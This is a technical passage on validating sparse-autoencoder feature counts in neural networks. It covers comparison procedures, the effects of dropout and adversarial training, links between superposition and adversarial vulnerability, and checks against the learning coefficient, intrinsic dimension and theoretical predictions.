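The earlier procedure for choosing SAE settings applies to each network separately. A comparison needs some further steps.

1. Use the same inputs for both networks, recorded at the same positions, and the same number of them. Check that both curves of F against sample size have levelled off, because the network with more rare features may need more inputs.

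2. Filter out extreme activations by the same rule and rescale what remains to the same average squared length.

3. Train new SAEs for each network or checkpoint. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint may reconstruct an earlier one badly, and F would then partly measure the poor fit.

4. Train each network's SAEs at several penalties and compare F at equal reconstruction error, measured as the fraction of variance left unexplained.

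5. Repeat the training of the networks as well as the SAEs.

Matching the error can reverse a result, as in this invented example.

| Penalty | A: variance unexplained | A: F | B: variance unexplained | B: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% | 260 | 8% | 250 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 210 | 16% | 190 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 150 | 30% | 120 |

A has a higher F than B at every penalty but a lower one at equal unexplained variance (210 against 250 at 8%, and also lower at 16%). The order changes because, at the same penalty, the SAEs for B leave out more of its activations. Equal error is not perfectly neutral either, since a noisier layer has more variance that an SAE should leave unexplained. Repeating the comparison at equal average numbers of active latents provides a second check. If matching by error and matching by active latents give different orders, the data do not support a ranking.

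Comparing networks of different widths also requires choosing how to set the dictionary size. If the dictionary is always four times the layer's width, a layer twice as wide gets twice as many latents. A fixed dictionary size avoids this but gives the narrower layer more latents per neuron. Neither choice is clearly right, so a claim about width should hold under both.

Repeating only the SAE training understates the uncertainty because it leaves out variation between networks. Suppose F has a standard deviation of 10 between networks trained with different seeds and 5 between SAEs trained on the same network. The average over fifteen SAEs on one network appears to have a standard error of 1.3, but its standard error as an estimate for that kind of network is about 10. Training five SAEs on each of three networks reduces this to about 6 with the same number of SAEs.

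### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Marshall and Kirchner had earlier found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because features survive better when spread over several neurons. This gives some reason to expect dropout to raise F.

Bereska and colleagues found the opposite. They trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the three parity tasks described earlier, using dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. F fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones.

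Neurons can share features without superposition, as the earlier example of two rotated features showed. Redundant encoding can also do this. For example, the directions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) across four neurons are perpendicular, and losing one neuron destroys neither feature. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant encoding uses up capacity, so the network drops its less essential features. This would also explain why narrow networks lose more features.

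But accuracy fell along with F, so a simpler explanation may be that the networks learned less. A network that has learned two of the parity tasks and guesses on the third would be about 83% accurate if the tasks are equally common. It might have a third fewer features even with no redundancy. One could separate the explanations by comparing networks with and without dropout at the same accuracy, for example by stopping training early for the networks without dropout.

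The networks compared at each width had the same architecture and task, so differences in width or task cannot explain the fall in F. F also fell steadily over ten dropout rates, which is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Feature splitting is a poor explanation for a halving of F, because the features that account for half the activation share would each have to split into four without dropout and not split at all with it.

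Activation scale remains a possible cause of the fall in F, because the paper describes no rescaling before SAE training. If dropout copied each feature onto four neurons at full strength, the activations would double in length and the effective penalty would halve. That would tend to raise F, so it could not explain the fall. If dropout made the activations smaller, part of the fall could come from the SAEs. Measuring the average length of the activations at each dropout rate would show whether this happened.

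### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition contributes to this vulnerability. When feature directions overlap, an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features, and the interference adds up to a large error in the feature that matters. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples. If superposition were the cause of the vulnerability, we would expect this training to reduce superposition.

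Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They varied the number of classes from 2 to 10 and the widths of several kinds of network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attacks could change each pixel by at most ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They trained a separate SAE for each layer, with their usual penalty and dictionary size.

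They fitted a line to F against ε and divided its slope by the value of F without adversarial training. A normalized slope of 1 means that F is 30% higher at an ε of 0.3 than without adversarial training. They then tested how the slope depends on the task and the network.

| Change in conditions | Change in normalized slope |
|---|---|
| One step up in classes (2, 3, 5, 10) | −0.745 ± 0.122 |
| Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST | −1.467 ± 0.156 |
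| One unit of log width, single-layer networks on MNIST | +0.220 ± 0.037 |
| One unit of log width, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +31.0 ± 2.0 |

F as much as doubled in two-class tasks. It fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks, mostly in early layers. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 hidden neurons had negative slopes on every task, while those with 512 had positive slopes even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes, in which networks with spare capacity add defensive features and networks without it drop features.

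The slopes are easier to judge as changes in F. Going from two classes to ten lowers the slope by about 2.2, which at an ε of 0.3 is a difference of 67% of the starting F. Going from 8 to 512 neurons raises the slope by about 0.9, a difference of 27%. The ResNet-18 slopes are on a different scale. They approach 80 in the widest network, which would mean a 25-fold rise in F at an ε of 0.3, but the attacks used on CIFAR-10 (ten steps of 2/255) can change a pixel by at most about 0.08. The slopes are so large mostly because the range of ε is much smaller. The ResNet-18 results also cover only four widths.

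Some of the reported uncertainties are probably too small. The regressions pool measurements on clean and attacked images, counting each network twice even though its two measurements are not independent. For the comparison of the clothing and digit datasets, the paper reports a difference of 1.467 with a standard error of 0.156. These figures would give a t statistic of 9.4, but the paper reports 2.4, with a p-value of 0.047. A t statistic of 2.4 implies a standard error of about 0.61, which would make the evidence much weaker.

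### What the adversarial results leave open

Attacked images also break the rule of using the same inputs, because each attack is designed for one network and grows with ε. A change in F may therefore come from the images. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that attacks raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of an image network from 126 to 351. This count differs from F, but it shows how strongly attacks can alter SAE activity in a single network. The clean images are better for comparing networks.

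The slopes for deeper networks also depend on how one combines the layers. Bereska and colleagues weight each layer by its number of parameters. In their three-layer network for MNIST, the first layer has about 90% of the hidden-layer parameters. In a ResNet-18, the last of the four groups of layers has about three quarters. F fell by up to 50% in the early layers of the ResNet and rose up to fourfold in the later ones, so the single positive slope mostly describes the later layers, and results by layer are more informative.

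Bereska and colleagues list several patterns that they cannot explain:

- In some conditions F rose at an ε of 0.1 and fell below its starting value at 0.3.
- The gap between clean and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.
- Two-class networks occasionally had a lower F than three-class ones, against the general trend.
- The largest reductions were in the first layer of fully connected networks but the second layer of convolutional ones.
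- Convolutional networks gave statistically stronger results (p below 0.02) than fully connected ones (p of about 0.09).

Fitting a straight line hides the first of these patterns, in which F rises before it falls. For example, if F is 1, 1.3, 1 and 0.7 times its starting value at the four levels of ε, the fitted slope is −1.2, which reflects only the overall decline.

Within each condition, the architecture, task and dictionary size stay fixed as ε changes, so none of them alone can explain a rise or fall in F. A distortion that always shifted F in the same direction under adversarial training also could not explain why F rises in some conditions and falls in others. However, the distortion could depend on width or task. As with dropout, the paper describes no rescaling of activations and uses a penalty of 0.1 throughout. If adversarial training makes activations larger in wide networks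 and smaller in narrow ones, the SAEs alone would tend to produce the reported pattern. Gorton and Lewis standardized activations because their distributions differed slightly between networks trained at different attack strengths.

Changing the number of classes also changes more than the difficulty of the task. Two MNIST classes have about a fifth as many training and test images as all ten, so the data may be less varied. A smaller starting F also makes the same absolute change a larger percentage, because adding 10 effective features doubles an F of 10 but raises an F of 100 by only 10%. Training on equal numbers of images and reporting absolute changes would help to show whether difficulty is responsible.

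### Other evidence that robustness reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis reached a different conclusion from Bereska and colleagues. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons, with and without adversarial training, and estimated the number of features from the sum of squared weights. Adversarial training lowered this estimate, but the sum depends on the scale of the weights, so the decrease does not by itself show that the networks dropped any features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It used synthetic data in which some features were known to be non-robust (useful on clean data but easily disrupted by small changes) and found that adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those features.

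For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used a different proxy, the reconstruction error of SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. They trained SAEs on versions of ResNet-18 that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. The SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other change that would lower the error. However, lower effective dimension could also lower it, because activations that vary along fewer directions are generally easier to reconstruct with a few latents.

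Reconstruction error and F can also rank two networks' complexity differently, even when both are accurate. Suppose each input to network A contains 10 of 100 equally common features, and each input to network B contains 5 of 200. An SAE limited to eight active latents per input can represent all five features in each of B's inputs but only eight of the ten in each of A's. B therefore has lower reconstruction error, even though its F is higher.

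The ImageNet result may still fit the account of Bereska and colleagues. They predict that the effective feature count falls when capacity is short, and 1,000 classes are a demanding task for a ResNet-18. But they offer no way to calculate in advance when demand exceeds capacity. Until someone does, both a rise and a fall would be consistent with their account in most new cases, which limits how much either result can support it.

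### Does superposition cause adversarial vulnerability?

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied superposition directly and measured its effect on adversarial vulnerability. Their synthetic networks receive numerical evidence for each of k classes, compress it into m dimensions and choose the class with the most evidence. The correct answer is a simple sum, so they can recalculate it after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

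The table gives the accuracy under attack for different numbers of classes per dimension (k/m).

| Dimensions (m) | k/m = 1 | k/m = 2 | k/m = 3 | k/m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy under attack falls steeply as more classes share each dimension. Stevinson and colleagues also used interference, the overlap between class directions, to derive the most effective change to the input. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this change, compared with about 0 for random changes. This is strong evidence that superposition is enough to make these networks vulnerable to attack.

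This does not show that superposition is necessary for attacks to succeed, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. In one experiment, they placed a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Widening that layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. The overlap also became a much worse predictor of the attacks, with the correlation falling from 0.89 to 0.16. Yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 58% to 89%. With less interference at the output, the attacks evidently succeeded in some other way, possibly through superposition in earlier layers.

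The findings of Stevinson and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Bereska and colleagues. If superposition can cause vulnerability, reducing it is one way to make a network more robust, but adversarial training may work in other ways. Bereska and colleagues' results count against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. The results do not show that superposition is harmless, although Bereska and colleagues describe them in the abstract as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

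A rise in F may not mean more superposition. If F rises from 100 to 200 in a layer of 512 neurons, ψ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the layer could still give every feature its own perpendicular direction. The same may well be true of the largest reported increases. With four latents per neuron, F cannot exceed four times the width, so a layer where F rose fourfold must have started with a ψ of 1 or less. Bereska and colleagues plot F relative to its starting value, so their plots don't show whether ψ crossed 1.

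F also does not measure how the directions are arranged, which can affect whether an attack works. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 pushes the activations along (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1), the attack does not affect it. If class 3 points along (1, −1), the same attack strongly suppresses it. Both arrangements have 1.5 classes per dimension, and F would be the same for both if the activation shares were equal.

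Adversarial training could therefore reduce harmful interference by rearranging directions while F stays the same or rises. Gorton and Lewis found some evidence of this in their toy networks. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. In one comparison, a standard network had about twice as much average overlap between features as a robust one.

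A direct test would measure F, ψ, accuracy under attack, and the overlap between feature directions, all in the same networks. If adversarial training lowers the overlap even where F rises, interference could still explain the vulnerability. If F, ψ and overlap all rise while the network becomes more robust, some other mechanism must be outweighing the interference.

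## Checking agreement with other complexity measures and with theory

Another way to check F is to compare it with other complexity measures on the same networks. Nobody knows the true feature count of a trained network, but a good proxy should agree with other good proxies and change as theory predicts.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists developed this approach for traits such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers should judge a test of such a trait by whether its scores fit a theory's predictions about the trait. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) distinguished convergent validity, which requires different measures of one construct to agree, from discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of something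 else.

Two scores can agree merely because they come from the same method, so Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods each. For F, the design could look like this.

| Construct | From an SAE | From the covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | F | participation ratio |
| Size of the activations | total latent activation | total variance |

Across a set of networks, F should correlate more strongly with the participation ratio than with total latent activation. If the opposite is true, F may partly reflect activation size, which can happen when every SAE has the same sparsity penalty.

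The networks in such a test should differ about as much as the ones researchers want to compare. Chanin found that the rank correlation between SAE quality metrics was 0.44 for four very different SAEs. For SAEs that differed in a single setting, it was 0.08, so their rankings under different metrics were almost unrelated.

Measures can also agree because they all miss the same thing. Shi and colleagues describe a test on models trained to play board games, where researchers know many properties of the board that a good SAE should detect. SAEs with 8,192 latents detected these properties better than SAEs with 4,096, but the metrics that don't use the known properties could not distinguish the two sizes. F doesn't use them either, so its agreement with another such metric is weaker evidence than agreement with known properties.

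### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures complexity from a network's weights instead of its activations. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the trained weights. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and the exponent λ is the LLC (this λ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty). The exact definition also allows a logarithmic factor.

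For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, the area is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and the LLC is 1/2. Each weight that independently affects the loss adds 1/2 to the LLC, and weights that don't affect it add nothing. A network with many interchangeable weight settings therefore has a low LLC for its size.

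Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a realistic network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines the gradient of the loss, random noise, and a pull of strength γ back towards the start. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at the trained weights}\right)$$

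where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples.

These settings affect the result. If the loss rises by $aw^2$ at a distance w along some direction, that direction contributes

$$\frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 for steep directions, as it should be, but close to 0 for shallow ones. With nβ at 2 and γ at 5, the values that Bereska and colleagues used, a direction with an a of 10 contributes 0.44 and one with an a of 0.1 contributes only 0.04.

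Unlike F, the LLC has known values for some networks with many layers of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the estimator, compared its estimates with theoretical values for deep linear networks of widely varying size. It also warns that the right step size differs between networks, so estimates may be poor without individual tuning. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested linear networks with an r-dimensional bottleneck. The estimates closely matched the shape of the predicted curve but were about 12% too low.

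For polynomials, the estimates also fell below theory. High powers of numbers below 1 barely affect the loss, so the sampler may undercount them. This explanation is more likely than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can give the same function when inputs lie in a short interval, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. Some of the polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could determine. The LLC is a useful comparison for F, but an estimated LLC is also a proxy and depends on the sampler's settings.

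### Nonlinear intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its close neighbours. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one coordinate locates a point along the curve. Their participation ratio is 2, because the circle as a whole spreads over two dimensions.

TWO-NN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is $2^{-d}$. That is a half on a line, a quarter on a plane, and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The average natural logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first is 1/d, so inverting this average gives an estimate of d. In many dimensions, real samples are rarely dense enough for this to work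 well, and the estimate tends to be too low.

Intrinsic dimension and F can differ even when both are accurate. Suppose a layer represents 100 equally common features, each with a continuous range of values, and every input contains three of them. Activations around a typical input can vary in only three ways, so the intrinsic dimension is 3, but F is 100. Intrinsic dimension is therefore closer to the number of features that vary at once than to the number a layer uses overall. The two measures can also differ when a layer represents a single angle around a circle. The intrinsic dimension is 1, but if an SAE covers the circle with twelve equally active latents, F is 12.

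### Two measures that fall together during grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to answer unseen examples correctly. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. They trained it on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. They saved 100 checkpoints from one run, one every 250 steps, and compared F with the LLC.

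F dropped sharply when the network began to generalize. The figure caption places this drop at "epoch 60", which probably means the 60th checkpoint, because 60 passes through so little data would take only about 540 steps. The LLC rose early in training and then declined smoothly. F and the LLC had a correlation of 0.908 (p < 0.001). Bereska and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that F measures model complexity, and the difference between the shapes of the two curves as a sign that F and the LLC capture different aspects of it.

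The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that both fall during training will correlate. Suppose F stays constant, drops once after a fraction p of the checkpoints, and then stays constant again. Its correlation with any quantity that declines in a straight line is

$$r = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For a drop at checkpoint 60 of 100, this gives a correlation of 0.85. The declining quantity could be the size of the weights, or simply the number of training steps left. A correlation of 0.908 with the LLC is only slightly higher than that 0.85.

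The p-value is also misleading because it treats the 100 checkpoints as independent. A network changes little in 250 steps, so each checkpoint mostly repeats the one before. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \rho_F\,\rho_L}{1 + \rho_F\,\rho_L}$$

where the two ρs are the correlations between successive values of F and of the LLC. If both were 0.95, the 100 checkpoints would be worth about five independent ones, and the p-value would be about 0.03. Even that is too generous, because the approximation assumes that neither series has a trend. The deeper problem is that all the checkpoints come from one network, and no number of checkpoints can show what happens in another.

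A better test would correlate the changes between checkpoints instead of the values. This removes the countdown problem, because a countdown changes by the same amount at every step and cannot predict when F drops. It also makes noise more prominent, so each checkpoint would need several SAEs. In this run, the LLC declines smoothly, which suggests that the changes would correlate much less than the values do.

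A stronger test would use many separately trained networks. Lakkapragada has already trained 500 on the same task with the same fraction of training data, which took just over a week on ordinary processors. He estimated the LLC before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. Calculating F at the same points would show whether F also falls most in the networks where the LLC fell most. The 332 networks that never grokked would serve as controls. If F falls as much in them over the same number of steps, its fall is largely unrelated to generalization.

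The rule for deciding when a network has changed should be chosen in advance. When Lakkapragada studied sudden transitions in toy superposition networks, the relationship between a transition's duration and its effect on loss and complexity changed direction depending on how transitions were detected. Rescaling the activations also matters, because weight decay (a training setting that steadily shrinks weights) could otherwise lower F.

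The behavior of intrinsic dimension is some independent evidence of a real change at generalization. *Less is More* (2025) measured the average local intrinsic dimension on the training data in several grokking runs. Generalization began at different times in different runs, but in each one the dimension fell as held-out accuracy rose. A shared trend is harder to invoke as the explanation when the timing matches across runs. The same check would be easy to do for F.

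### The curve across Pythia-70M's layers

In Pythia-70M, F rises in the early layers, falls in the middle, rises again and then falls at the end. Bereska and colleagues compare this with the "hunchback" that Ansuini and colleagues found in image networks in 2019, where intrinsic dimension rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones. Bereska and colleagues did not report the intrinsic dimension of Pythia-70M.

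The resemblance is weak. The curve of F rises twice, whereas a hunchback curve rises only once, and the main similarity is an early peak. The model has only six layers, so if the values of F were in random order, the highest would fall in the second or third layer one time in three. The SAEs also reconstruct some layers better than others, which could change the shape of the curve.

More recent work shows that the hunchback does occur in language models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured six models from three families, and in each one intrinsic dimension rose and then fell towards the final layer. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found a slight rise and fall in a participation ratio calculated within documents. It is therefore reasonable to expect some complexity measures to peak before the last layer, but such peaks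 are too common to be good evidence that any particular measure is valid.

The size of the intrinsic dimension is harder to reconcile with the idea that it tracks how much a model represents. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the TWO-NN estimate peaked at 19 to 22 in all six models, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found values of 5 to 38 in models with widths of 768 to 4,096. Its better-performing Llama models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer, and the paper calls intrinsic dimension a weak proxy for generalization. If larger models represent more things than smaller ones, as they presumably do, intrinsic dimension misses most of the difference, and agreement with it would not show that F can compare models of different sizes.

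A proper comparison would calculate F, the participation ratio and intrinsic dimension from the same activations of Pythia-70M, separately for the MLPs, the attention blocks and the residual stream. Comparing the measures over the course of training would be a stricter test. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* reports that the participation ratio of Pythia-1.4B dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. A measure that only tracks the number of training steps could not reproduce that pattern. If F did, that would be much stronger evidence of convergent validity than a correlation between two declining curves.

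### Complexity as the number of neurons needed together

*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) defines representational complexity, C, as the average number of neurons that someone has to observe at once to obtain a piece of information about the correct label. This is quite different from what F measures.

Ordinary information theory can't provide this average, because it can't separate information that either of two neurons provides from information that only both provide together. Partial information decomposition divides the total information into parts according to which groups of neurons provide each one. If part α contains $\Pi_\alpha$ bits and the smallest group that provides it has $m_\alpha$ neurons, then

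$$C = \frac{\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha}{\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha}$$

The following examples come from Ehrlich and colleagues, with all labels equally common.

| How the neurons represent the label | Labels | C |
|---|---|---|
| Four neurons, one for each label | 4 | 1 |
| Four neurons, a two-digit binary code with each digit stored twice | 4 | 1.21 |
| Four neurons, a four-digit binary code | 16 | 1.67 |
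| Sixteen neurons, one for each label | 16 | 1 |
| Two neurons, label depends on whether exactly one is high | 2 | 1.89 |
| Three neurons, label depends on whether the number that are high is odd | 2 | 2.83 |

If a layer has one neuron for each label, C stays at 1 when the number of labels rises from 4 to 16. With an SAE that has one latent for each label, F would rise from 4 to 16. Representing more labels in the same kind of code should therefore raise F but not C, which makes C more useful for testing discriminant validity than convergent validity.

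Ehrlich and colleagues also compared C with intrinsic dimension in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. They estimated intrinsic dimension by counting the large singular values among each activation pattern's 100 nearest neighbours. Both measures fell over training, although intrinsic dimension rose at first. C also fell from each hidden layer to the next, but intrinsic dimension had no consistent order across layers, possibly because C measures only information about the label, while intrinsic dimension reflects everything that makes the activations vary. Two measures can therefore follow the same trend during training but rank the layers' complexity differently, which is another reason not to rely on the grokking correlation.

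Computing C is practical only for tiny layers, because five neurons produce 7,579 parts and six produce over 7.8 million. For larger layers, grouping neurons and treating each group as one neuron gives a lower bound on C, and multiplying that bound by the group size gives an upper bound. Splitting the 48 neurons in the modular addition network into five groups would put up to ten neurons in each, so the bounds would differ by a factor of ten.

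### Testing a proxy against a theorem

When no trusted measure exists for comparison, theory may still predict how a valid one must move. Mencattini and colleagues apply this idea to polysemanticity in SAEs, meaning the extent to which each latent mixes several concepts. With known concept directions, they define it as the average over latents of

$$1 - \left(\text{highest cosine similarity with any concept}\right)^2$$

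This is 0 when every latent matches one concept and rises as latents become mixtures of concepts. They explained earlier why mixing can help an SAE when concepts occur together. The audit relies on a more general result.

Suppose we allow an SAE at most 20 active latents per input and 10% reconstruction error, and look for the least polysemantic SAE that meets both limits. If we loosen the limits to 40 latents and 12%, every SAE that qualified before still qualifies, so the lowest achievable polysemanticity cannot rise. Proxies for polysemanticity should behave the same way.

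To check this, Mencattini and colleagues took existing SAEs and scores from SAEBench and found every pair in which one SAE had fewer active latents, less error, or both, and was higher on neither. They counted a violation when a metric rated that SAE as less polysemantic than the other. A faithful metric should have no violations, and a random one should have them in about 50% of pairs.

| Metric | Violations, TopK SAEs | Violations, ReLU SAEs |
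|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | 89% | 99% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 61% | 86% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

Random variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the result on automated explanation. When Chanin scored one SAE five times with different seeds, the scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Sparse probing did best on TopK SAEs but worse than chance on ReLU SAEs, so it did not clearly pass the audit.

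However, the violations do not show that a metric is wrong, because the theorem concerns the best achievable SAE within each pair of limits, and the trained SAEs compared in the audit may fall short of that. The following invented scores show the difference.

| SAE | Active latents | Error | Polysemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% | 0.30 |
| B | 40 | 12% | 0.45 |
| C | 40 | 8% | 0.25 |

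The audit would compare A and C with B, which has looser limits but a worse score than either, so the violation rate is 100%. Yet the lowest score falls from 0.30 within A's limits to 0.25 within B's limits, as the theorem requires. B may be a poorly trained SAE with high error and badly mixed latents, in which case even a perfect measure of polysemanticity would produce the same violations.

Dictionary size could explain many of the violations by automated explanation scores. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved both reconstruction and automated explanation scores for every SAE design. At equal sparsity, the larger SAE therefore has tighter limits and a better score, which counts as a violation in the audit. Comparing only SAEs with the same dictionary size would show how much of the 89% remains.

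The theorem also holds for any score assigned to an SAE, even a random one, because its proof uses only the fact that looser limits admit more SAEs. The audit tests a metric together with the assumption that trained SAEs are close to the best achievable. If a metric fails the audit, either the metric or the assumption could be wrong.

Mencattini and colleagues describe the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so passing would not validate a metric either. A score equal to 1 divided by the average number of active latents uses no information about what the latents represent, but it would have no violations, because an SAE with looser limits never has fewer active latents.

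F could face a theoretical test with a more specific prediction. Take two unrelated networks, run them on independently chosen inputs, and join one layer from each into a single list of activations. The joined layer represents the features of both, so its effective number follows from the chain rule for entropy. If each network supplies half of the total latent activation, the prediction is

$$F_{\text{joined}} = 2\sqrt{F_A F_B}$$

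Joining layers with F values of 200 and 450 should give an F of 600. To test this, researchers would train a new SAE on the joined activations, with the same penalty and as many latents as the two original SAEs together. A result far from 600 would show, without their having to know what the features are, that the SAE merges or divides features differently when there are more of them. But a result of 600 would not show that 200 and 450 were right. If the SAEs split all features to the same degree, all three values would be multiplied by the same factor, and the expected relationship between them would still hold.
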